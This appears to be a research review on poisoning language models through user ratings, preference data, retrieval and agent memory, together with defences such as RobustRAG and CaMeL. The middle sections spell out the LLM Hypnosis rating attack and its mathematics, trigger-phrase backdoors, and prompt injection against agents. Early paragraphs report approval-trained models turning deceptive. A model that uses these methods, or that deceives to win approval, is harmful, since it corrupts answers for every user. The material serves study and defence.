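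Competition for approval can also encourage dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so disinformation may still be uncommon after nearly tripling if it started from a low level.

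The best evidence on real ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify over 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of either had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

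Ratings fell only where users had recognised the harm. For instance, users gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they had sent a message Claude wrote and came back to say they regretted it. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief received above average ratings, presumably because the user still believed it. This supports a narrower version of Cursor's argument, in which users expose the failures they notice but may reward failures that escape their attention.

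Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, where the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

A reward model trained for other aims may not reproduce users' preference for harmful deference. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such deference. The responses it picked supported harmful deference about as often as those picked without it, whereas raw thumbs ratings might have made the problem worse.

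### Which companies train on their users' chats

Most large providers train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user objects. The table gives the settings as of September 2026, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

| Service | Training on personal chats | How a user can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | A setting |
| Claude | On unless the user declines | A setting |
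| Gemini | On by default | A setting |
| Microsoft Copilot | On by default, but off for voice conversations | Separate settings for the two kinds |
| Grok | On by default, including public posts on X | A setting |
| Meta AI | On | No way out in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU |

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, adds Amazon to the companies that train by default.

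Anthropic's training on Claude chats falls between default and consent. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it asked existing users to accept or decline by 28 September. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice to opt in, while Kantrowitz counts it as a default because training continues unless the user turns the setting off. Both descriptions are partly right, since existing users did have to choose. Anthropic keeps the chats of users who take part for up to five years.

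Google used to link AI training to chat history in Gemini, so users who refused training also lost their chat history. It has begun to separate the two settings, as UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings* reports, but users still have to find the training setting and turn it off. The new choice applies only to future conversations.

Business customers usually have the opposite default. Anthropic's change does not apply to its commercial services or to software that uses Claude through its programming interface (API). OpenAI's exclusion of business accounts also covers API data, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026). These exclusions protect the customer's data but don't keep other people's feedback out of the model. If the online shop runs its assistant on a provider's API, its customers' chats may stay out of training,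 but the next checkpoint it receives may still reflect the tastes of millions of personal users.

The settings also don't specify how a company uses the chats. It might use them as training text, as tests, or as a source of rewards, and each use affects the model differently. OpenAI and Cursor have described using customers' reactions as rewards in released models, and Meta has done so in a live experiment. Sharma and colleagues analyse Claude's thumbs ratings and warn of bad incentives if such ratings train a reward model, but they don't say that Anthropic uses them this way.

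## False ratings that change the model for every user

A user can also rate an assistant's answers dishonestly in order to change the model. If the developer trains on those ratings, the change reaches everyone who uses the next checkpoint. *LLM Hypnosis*, a study released in 2025 and revised in 2026, tested how much one ordinary user could change a model this way. The dishonest ratings led models to choose false statements in multiple-choice tests and to write insecure code, but the false claims mostly did not appear when the researchers asked open-ended factual questions.

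### An attacker who can only ask and rate

Researchers had poisoned preference data before, but they usually gave the attacker access to the training files. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, review several of these attacks. Wang and colleagues changed the labels that recorded which response people preferred, without changing the responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues added new pairs of responses. Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker wants when a prompt contains a secret phrase, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

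A user who rates answers in a chat window has much less control. They choose the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes the responses, so they can reward only what it produces. It seems hard to teach a model a false claim that way. The model will rarely give the false answer to a plain question, and if the user tells it to repeat a false sentence, a thumbs-up would seem to teach it only to follow such instructions.

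The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* uses the randomness in a model's output. The attacker supplies two statements, one false and one harmless, and asks the model to pick one at random. They give a thumbs-up when it returns the false statement, or a thumbs-down when it returns the harmless one, and repeat this many times. If the attack works, a model trained on these ratings is more likely to make the false statement to other users, even when they ask a plain question that doesn't involve a random choice.

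A fraudster could try this against the online shop without changing its files. They would repeatedly ask a public chatbot whether the shop's return period is 60 days or 30, and rate the answer highly whenever it was "60 days". Shoppers who later asked that chatbot about returns might then get the wrong period. The shop's own assistant would be better protected, even if it ran on the same provider's model, because its search normally adds the current policy to the input.

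The researchers simulated the attack on open models. They used a program to assemble training records, each with a prompt, a response and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the models on those records. They also warned major AI companies about the weakness.

### How a rating changes the weights

The study's main training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It suits thumbs ratings because it needs only single responses marked as good or bad. For each rated response, the training software calculates a number called the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

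KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy saved before training began. For each response, it calculates

r = log(probability of the response in the trained model / its probability in the frozen copy)

The loss depends on the rating:

loss for a thumbs-up = λ₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for a thumbs-down = λ₂ × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

The terms work as follows:

- r measures how far training has moved this response. It is 0 at the start, about 0.69 once the response has become twice as likely, and about −0.69 once it has become half as likely.
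- z is a reference point, an estimate of how far the trained model has drifted from the frozen copy overall. Liked responses should end up above it and disliked ones below it. The method's name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an input of 0. Its curve flattens at both ends, so a response that training has already moved a long way gets little further push.
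- β sets how soon the curve flattens. The researchers used the default value of 0.1, which leaves room for large changes.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much likes and dislikes count. An operator can raise one of them if users give that kind of rating less often.

With λ₁ and λ₂ set to 1, the loss starts at 0.5 for either rating because r and z are both 0. If training doubles the probability of a liked response while z stays near 0, the loss for that response falls to about 0.48. The software keeps making such changes across all the rated responses.

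Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs instead. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give the loss for one pair in a form equivalent to

loss = −log σ(β(r of the preferred response − r of the rejected response))

The DPO loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no z because it compares the two responses with each other. A chatbot could collect such pairs by showing a user two answers and asking which is better.

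### Why uncertain answers teach the most

A short calculation shows why the attacker asks for a random choice. Suppose the attacker's prompt allows only two answers, and the model gives the false one with probability p. A single score s determines p through the logistic function, p = σ(s), so raising s makes the false answer more likely.

A slight increase in s raises the logarithm of the false answer's probability at a rate of 1 − p. It lowers the logarithm of the true answer's probability at a rate of p. On the first training step, KTO multiplies both rates by the same constant, c, which equals β/4 when λ₁ and λ₂ are 1. If the attacker rates every response, one of two things happens:

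- With probability p, the model gives the false answer and the attacker likes it. This pushes s up by an amount proportional to c(1 − p).
- With probability 1 − p, the model gives the true answer and the attacker dislikes it. This pushes s up by an amount proportional to cp.

Weighting each push by its probability gives

expected push = p × c(1 − p) + (1 − p) × cp = 2c × p(1 − p)

An attacker who rates only the false answers gets half of this, which is still proportional to p(1 − p).

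| What the attacker asks | Chance of the false answer, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| An uneven random choice | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| An even random choice | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| An order to give the false answer | 0.99 | about 0.01 |

The probabilities are invented, but they show how the three approaches compare. With a plain question, a thumbs-up on the false answer would have a strong effect, but the model gives that answer only once in a hundred attempts. With a direct order, the model nearly always gives the false answer, so rewarding it changes little. An even random choice has about 25 times the expected effect of either. The choice doesn't have to be exactly even, since a model that picks the false statement 30% of the time still gives the attacker most of the benefit.

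DPO leads to the same expression for a different reason. An attacker who asks the same question twice gets a usable pair only if the two answers differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99.

The calculation covers only the first training step, because the constant changes once the trained model moves away from its frozen copy. It also covers only the attacker's own prompt. The formula doesn't guarantee that a model rewarded for saying "60 days" in a random choice will say it when a shopper asks a normal question. Experiments are needed to find out whether the effect spreads that far.

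### Multiple-choice successes and open-ended failures

The researchers trained models with about 7 billion weights, including one called Zephyr-7B-beta. They tried to plant claims about an invented African jungle animal called a "Wag" and fake financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. They also tried to make the models write programs that don't check a website's security certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the site.

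In the main multiple-choice test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned. The model chose the false statement in 5% of cases before training. After training, it did so in 51% of cases in one test and 65% in another, although the attacker could only influence the training data through ratings. An attacker with direct access to the training data, who could pair a plain question with the false answer, reached 97%.

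The 51% could also come from training that only made the model unsure about Wags. The study's sample question offers just two statements, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The 65% is harder to explain by guessing.

The attack on facts was weak when models were asked open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. In most tests, models answered questions like "What is a Wag?" as they had before the poisoned training. (The word was not completely new to them, since one of the ordinary answers described Wag as a dog-walking app.) Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of the answers showed the false claim, and a single user is unlikely to supply half of a provider's feedback.

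GPT-4o scored each of these open answers for repeating the false claims and, separately, for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The researchers combined the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively, and counted an answer as poisoned if the result was at least 0.4. Subtle influence alone could therefore never make an answer count as poisoned, so the measure could miss a model that had become slightly less reliable on the subject without repeating any planted claim.

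Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two formats. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, to a fifth of its usual value because KTO could otherwise make the model's output collapse. They partly compensated by training on the data three times instead of once. A provider would also have to keep its model usable, so the lower learning rate is probably more realistic.

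Poisoning worked much better for insecure code than for false facts. The insecure setting appeared in 60% of open-ended outputs, and the 2025 version of the study reports that a few hundred poisoned ratings were enough to shift the model's code. This is probably because adding one setting turns off the certificate check and leaves the rest of the program normal, while a false fact has to replace the model's whole answer. But the study tested only one kind of security flaw, so it's unclear whether others would be as easy to plant.

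The insecure model also did about as well as before on a short version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so a developer that tested new checkpoints only for overall ability would probably release it.

The first version of the study covered only KTO, and the researchers named this as a limitation. For the revision, they repeated the baseline tests with DPO, using the same base model and amounts of poisoned data. They concluded that the weakness isn't specific to one loss. The effects under DPO were small, though, so nearly all the evidence that such an attack could matter in practice comes from KTO.

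It is also uncertain how well the attack works when poisoned feedback is diluted with ordinary feedback. The 2025 version describes the attack as still effective when ordinary feedback outnumbered poisoned feedback by orders of magnitude. One diluted test gave a figure of 73%, but the two versions appear to give different numbers of poisoned examples for that test. The ratio of ordinary to poisoned feedback is therefore unclear, so the 73% can't show how much dilution the attack survives.

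### Whether the number or the share matters

Providers have far more than 2,000 ratings. Meta, for instance, used a million examples to train a reward model that predicts heart reactions. If the attack needs about 200 poisoned ratings however large the dataset is, one patient person could supply them. But if it needs 10% of the data, the attacker would have to produce 100,000 ratings for a dataset the size of Meta's.

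The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, regardless of model size, comes from backdoors. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In their tests, 100 documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

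They found much the same in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data again made little difference.

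These results don't transfer directly to false ratings. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the training text, and they didn't test preference tuning. A trigger also helps the attacker because clean data almost never contains the secret phrase, so it rarely contradicts the planted behaviour. In the Llama experiment, the extra clean data was all harmless requests, so it didn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was present. False ratings without a trigger are meant to change answers to ordinary questions, which honest users may also be rating.

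The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for preferences that both DPO and standard reward models use, shows how much honest ratings on the same question could matter. It gives each response a score and uses the scores to predict how often people will prefer one response to another. Suppose 200 false comparisons favour "60 days" as the answer to a question about a return period, and 50 honest ones favour "30 days". A model fitted to all 250 will predict that people prefer "60 days" 80% of the time. With 1,800 honest comparisons instead of 50, the prediction falls to 10%. A million comparisons about recipes would change neither figure, as long as the scores for recipes and return periods are independent. In a language model they aren't fully independent, because the same weights affect both.

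Formal theory supports the same conclusion, though less firmly than some researchers suggest. Nika and colleagues calculated how many poisoned pairs are enough to force a chosen behaviour on a simplified model that already has honest data, and found that the number grows with the size of the existing dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe this as proof that an attacker needs poisoned pairs in proportion to the original data. But the result is an upper bound, so fewer pairs might also be enough. The lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the existing dataset, so for a large dataset it is negative and doesn't establish a minimum.

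Yang, Xu and Lai then derive a more useful lower bound on the number of existing DPO labels an attacker must reverse. They assume that the model has already adopted the attacker's target behaviour and measure how strongly the honest data would pull it back. If that pull is g, the attacker must reverse at least g/(2β) labels. With a β of 0.1 and a pull of 20, the minimum is 100. Honest comparisons that contradict the target increase g, while unrelated ones should add little. The proof covers simplified models in which only the last layer can change, and a chatbot user adds ratings instead of reversing old ones. Still, the result suggests that the amount of contrary feedback matters more than the total amount.

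Another result from Souly and colleagues fits this view. After a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on at least 100 examples of answering German questions in English, its German backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. The poisoned Llama model's backdoor had almost disappeared after training on 100,000 ordinary examples. The tests used different models and planted behaviours, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a small amount of closely related data can weaken a backdoor as much as a large amount of general data.

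### Recent tests with poisoned preferences

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the poisoning of preference data directly. They used a trigger phrase meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and switched the preferred and rejected responses in a small share of the pairs. With DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time when 1.5% of the pairs were switched, and 100% of the time at 2%. The paper reports the amount of poisoned data only as a share, so the result doesn't show whether the same number of pairs would work in a much larger dataset.

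The training method made a large difference. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on the switched pairs and then used it to train the language model, the attack had almost no effect, even with 5% of pairs poisoned. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and colleagues also found DPO easier to poison than this two-step method. The two-step method may be harder to poison because the reward model has to learn the planted preference before the language model can.

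That protection failed when an attacker had also poisoned an earlier stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues first planted the trigger in the example answers that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Clean preference tuning then seemed to remove the backdoor, but poisoning a small share of the preference data restored it. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and 1% of the preference pairs gave the attack a 100% success rate. After clean DPO, the attack had failed even with 4% of the refusal examples poisoned. Combined attacks also worked on larger models trained through a reward model. A developer that tests each data source separately could therefore judge both harmless and still release a compromised model.

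*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a less alarming result for an attack triggered by a subject rather than a fixed phrase. The model was supposed to express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerned it. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, a Pythia model did so in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 7%. Yet the models had learned the preference in the training pairs, in that they tended to assign the poisoned response a higher probability than the normal one.

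The same gap may explain why the false facts in *LLM Hypnosis* did better in multiple-choice tests than in open answers. Preference tuning changes how likely one response is compared with another. A false statement can become ten times as likely as the alternative in the training data and still be rare in open answers, because the model can respond in thousands of other ways that a multiple-choice test rules out.

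| Study | Training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 250 documents | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | German after a trigger phrase | 50–90 examples among 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Harmful help after a trigger phrase | 1.5% of pairs | 92.8% |
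| Sanderson and colleagues | Through a reward model | Harmful help after a trigger phrase | 5% of pairs | Near zero |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | DPO | Negative views whenever AI comes up | 10% of pairs | 30% and 7% |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | KTO | False facts in open answers, no trigger | 5,000 of 10,000 examples | 16% |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | KTO | Insecure code in open answers, no trigger | A few hundred ratings shifted the model in the first version | 60% in the revised version |

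In these experiments, attacks with trigger phrases worked best, and attempts to plant false facts without a trigger worked poorly even when a very high share of the data was poisoned. None of the preference experiments establishes whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* comes closest. Its dataset sizes included 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with poisoned shares mostly between 10% and 40%, but that tenfold range is much narrower than the hundredfold range in the fine-tuning experiments with triggers. For now, the most plausible reading is that unrelated feedback weakens an attack only slightly, while honest feedback on the same question weakens it a lot. If so, obscure subjects would be the easiest targets, as they are for planted web pages, although a model's earlier knowledge also seems to make false claims harder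 to plant.

### What happens to ratings at commercial providers

OpenAI used thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update and Cursor trains on users' reactions, but outsiders don't know enough about either process to estimate how much one dishonest user could change. The effect depends partly on whether a provider trains its model on ratings directly, as in KTO, or through a reward model. The near-zero result for poisoned reward models is encouraging, but it comes from testing a trigger-phrase attack on a few open models. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings might respond differently to hundreds of likes for the same false claim.

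A provider may also give ratings little weight compared with other signals. Some training uses no ratings. Sanderson and colleagues point out that when software scores responses by a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, there are no preference labels to poison. Such rules are easier to write for mathematics than for taste or tone, so ratings probably have the most influence where software can't check the answer.

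Providers also don't disclose how many ratings from one person reach the training data. A provider might limit what a single account can contribute or filter out strange conversations, and *LLM Hypnosis* acknowledges that companies' existing filters may already stop the attack it describes. Hundreds of requests to choose at random between the same two statements would look unusual if anyone examined them together. An attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, but that would take more effort than the single user in the study needed.

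Larger models are not clearly harder to poison. Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents for their largest model than for their smallest, and Sanderson and colleagues found that combined poisoning worked on their larger reward models but not on the smallest. Both studies used triggers, and both tested models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. False ratings could therefore affect a commercial model less or more than they affected the 7-billion-weight models, and only a test on a provider's own training process would show which.

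## Screening data and feedback before the system uses them

Most checks on incoming data look for signs of an attack, so they tend to miss sincere mistakes and false statements in ordinary prose. Checking where the data came from can catch both, but it also shuts out useful material.

### Approved sources and write permissions

The simplest way to keep the draft returns page out of the shop's answers is to keep it out of the search index. The shop could index only the documents on an approved list, instead of a whole shared drive, and allow only the people responsible for each policy to edit that list. The search then can't return the draft, however well its wording matches a customer's question.

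*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict version of this rule for agent memory, called write authorisation. Every entry must have a known source, and the system must confirm the source's identity, tie it to that entry and check that the policy in force at the time allowed the write. A document whose only evidence of approval is its own text would fail. The rule would also suit a search index, where an employee with a valid login would still need specific permission to add a returns policy. Microsoft recommends using fixed software to enforce such limits on memory, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier.

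These recommendations come without measured results, but their drawbacks are fairly predictable. Somebody has to maintain the list, and useful unofficial knowledge stays out, such as the spreadsheet the mining company's engineer had kept for ten years. Approving each version of a page separately would stop later edits from inheriting an old approval, but urgent corrections would have to wait for the approver.

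### Answering from each passage separately

An approved-source list is of little use for the open web, where an operator can't review every page. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much each retrieved passage can affect the answer, because some passages may be bad.

Instead of putting all the passages into one input, RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time, or a small group, and then combines the separate answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. If an attacker controls at most b of the retrieved passages, the result is safe when, among the genuine passages,

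votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > b

Suppose the shop's search returns ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, five lead the model to answer "30 days", one old support ticket leads it to answer "60 days", and three are irrelevant, so it answers "I don't know" for those. "30 days" has a lead of 4, which one planted passage can't overturn. But if only one official document mentions the return period, the lead is 1, and the planted passage can force a tie.

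Voting doesn't work for free-form answers, because "30 days" and "a month from delivery" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords alone. The second has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next word. No probability exceeds 1, so a bad passage can add at most 1 to a word's total.

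For each test question, the researchers calculated whether any planted passage could make the answer wrong. If none could, the answer is guaranteed to withstand even an attacker who knows the question and every detail of the software. The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls only a few of the retrieved passages, normally one in ten, and leaves the others unchanged apart from pushing out the lowest-ranked. Useful genuine passages must also outnumber the bad ones. With five bad passages in ten, the guarantee covered no questions, so it would not have helped in PoisonedRAG's main tests, where planted texts could make up all the retrieved passages.

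On 100 questions about recent news, a small Mistral model answered 69% correctly with ordinary RAG and 71% with the keyword method. When the researchers planted a PoisonedRAG text, the model using the keyword method still answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's answer in 15% of cases, compared with 80% with ordinary RAG. An attack designed specifically against RobustRAG might do better than PoisonedRAG, but it could not push accuracy below 38%, the share of questions covered by the guarantee.

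RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG. Accuracy on short questions fell by at most 7 percentage points, but scores for long answers fell more. The Mistral model's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and between 63.4 and 71.2 with the three versions of RobustRAG. RobustRAG also has difficulty with questions that require combining several passages, for instance if one document gives the return period and another excludes sale items.

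The method protects against bad passages, whoever wrote them, as long as they are a minority. It would therefore outvote a single forgotten draft, but five forgotten copies of the old policy would outvote the current one. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method, also assumes that bad passages are a minority. It combines answers from random subsets of the retrieved passages, and by default only one in eight passages in its tests is bad.

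### Checks on what an agent remembers

A memory system can screen entries when saving them, when retrieving them, or both. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested both kinds of check in Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's own company.

Aegis's write filter looks for suspicious content. It caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained typical attack words. But it stopped none of 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists. These statements cut the accuracy of answers from 85% to 30%. A filter would need to have the correct answer already to recognise such a statement as false.

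An *origin label* records how an entry arrived, whether or not it is true. Aegis gives entries from web pages and tool results a trust value of 0, and entries from the user's own conversations 0.7. When it searches the memory, it ranks entries mainly by

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust value)

An untrusted entry therefore outranks one from the user if its lead in similarity is greater than

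0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

The planted statements had a lead of about 0.32 because their wording followed the questions.

| Similarity weight | Trust weight | Lead an untrusted entry needs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ranking off | – | None | 30.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.15 (original setting) | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The original setting made no measurable difference, as the formula predicts. The stronger one helped, but by shutting out nearly everything untrusted. When Karunanidhi labeled the evidence needed for the correct answers as untrusted and planted nothing, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The search returned none of that evidence for any of 120 questions. At the shop, this setting could hide a customer's real change of address because it came by email. The failure was visible, though, because the model's response was some form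 of "I don't know" in 96% of cases. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries may be untrusted, instead of lowering the scores of untrusted entries, but has not built this.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a better result for small models that share memories. Ranking memories partly by their origin cut the success rate of poisoning between agents from over 60% to 3%, with no loss of accuracy. However, the planted entries contained instructions, which the system also penalized, so plain false statements would probably be harder to stop.

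Labels can also disappear. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a web page in its own words and saves the summary as if it were its own knowledge. The defence is to attach the origin at the first write and carry it through every later summary. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) adds a limit:

trust = the lower of (trust in the origin, trust in the content)

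With a limit on trust for web pages, a stranger's page can't exceed that limit by sounding confident. Without the limit, planted text that sounded confident received high trust.

*Risk scores* combine several warning signs into one number. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues score each candidate entry by running its code in an isolated environment, searching for known poisoning phrases and comparing its answer with the correct one from the test data. A hospital couldn't run that last check because it wouldn't know the correct answer in advance. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint recommends rejecting high-risk entries, quarantining them, marking them as untrusted or showing them to the user for confirmation. The article gives no measurements to support this advice.

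*Conflict checks* compare entries with one another. Lin and colleagues describe A-MemGuard, which compares what several related memories each imply for the task and treats disagreement as a warning. Such a check can't test the first entry on a subject because there is nothing to compare it with. It also can't distinguish a false change of address from an attacker from a real one. Once a planted entry has produced copies, the check may favor them because they outnumber the accurate entries.

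Asking the user to confirm can settle some of these conflicts. Asking "Send copies of your invoices to this address from now on?" would expose the false preference from the earlier example, especially if the question named the email that the preference came from. Microsoft automates part of this in Copilot for Microsoft 365, which compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted, but it does not publish a success rate. If a system asks every time, however, users who see many such questions start to approve them without reading.

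These checks also run when nobody is attacking, so they can remove harmless data. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how often this happened in five long, harmless conversations. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of messages. A second check, on memories at retrieval, dropped 2.2% of those it judged but affected 14.9% of questions, because it judged the same memory again each time the search returned it. In a blind audit, 48 of 50 sampled removals had no justification in the content, perhaps because the check saw only a short note without the surrounding conversation.

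Even so, Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, although the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Running all four defences together increased token use by 4.5%. One of them, the origin check, never blocked anything because every message in the data counted as the user's own. Its zero overhead therefore doesn't apply to an assistant that reads email all day.

No common test yet shows which memory defence works best. Yang and colleagues leave a systematic comparison on MemoryDojo to future work.

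### Stopping untrusted text from choosing actions

An agent that can send money needs more protection than one that only answers questions. Many operators put a filter in front of the model to remove suspected malicious instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The model already resisted over 90% of a standard set of attacks on its own. Adding the filter stopped the rest but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

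CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't try to recognise attacks. It lets the model choose its actions before it has seen any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which would work as follows if an employee asked the shop's assistant to refund the order mentioned in a customer's email:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that opens the email, finds the order number, looks up the order and refunds it.
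2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. To find the order number, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. It stores the answer with a tag showing that it came from an email, and the planning model never sees the email's text.
4. Before paying, the interpreter checks the tags against the shop's policy. The policy might require the amount and the bank details to come from the shop's own order system.

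A hidden instruction in the email to send €900 to another account can't add a payment, because the program is already written. It could still make the second model return the wrong order number. A strict policy could block every refund that depends on text from an email, but it would also block the employee's legitimate request.

This conflict accounts for much of CaMeL's disadvantage. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and tested a new design, Randori, on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads during simulated office and personal tasks. Each system attempted each of 16 tasks three times.

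| Design | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way, and some of the attack runs on CaMeL didn't finish. But the policies clearly reduced task completion a lot and stopped only a few extra attacks. They stopped so few partly because, in two-thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the agent's program would never contain, so separating the two models was enough to stop the attack. An attacker who can guess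 the program would try to change the values in it instead, and then the policies would matter more.

Researchers disagree about how serious the loss in completed tasks is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The rerun gives some reason for doubt, since the same models completed far more tasks with the policies off, and better code won't help with a task that the policy forbids. A design from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also completed fewer of AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks with policies, dropping from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

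A simpler defence may sometimes be better. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. On these figures, PromptArmor looks preferable for a travel assistant, but a bank might still choose CaMeL because an attacker can keep rewording a text until it passes a filter.

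CaMeL can't do some tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planner can't write the program in advance if the steps are in the untrusted text, as when a user asks an agent to follow an online installation guide. CaMeL also doesn't stop an assistant from repeating a false statement. If a planted document says "60 days" and the employee only asked a question, the assistant takes no action that a policy could block.

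Later designs try to recover the lost tasks. Randori first tests its program in a simulated environment, so that it can correct the program before using real data. The planner can also mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. This helps with legitimate requests, but both successful attacks exploited it. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the advance permission, Randori blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks.

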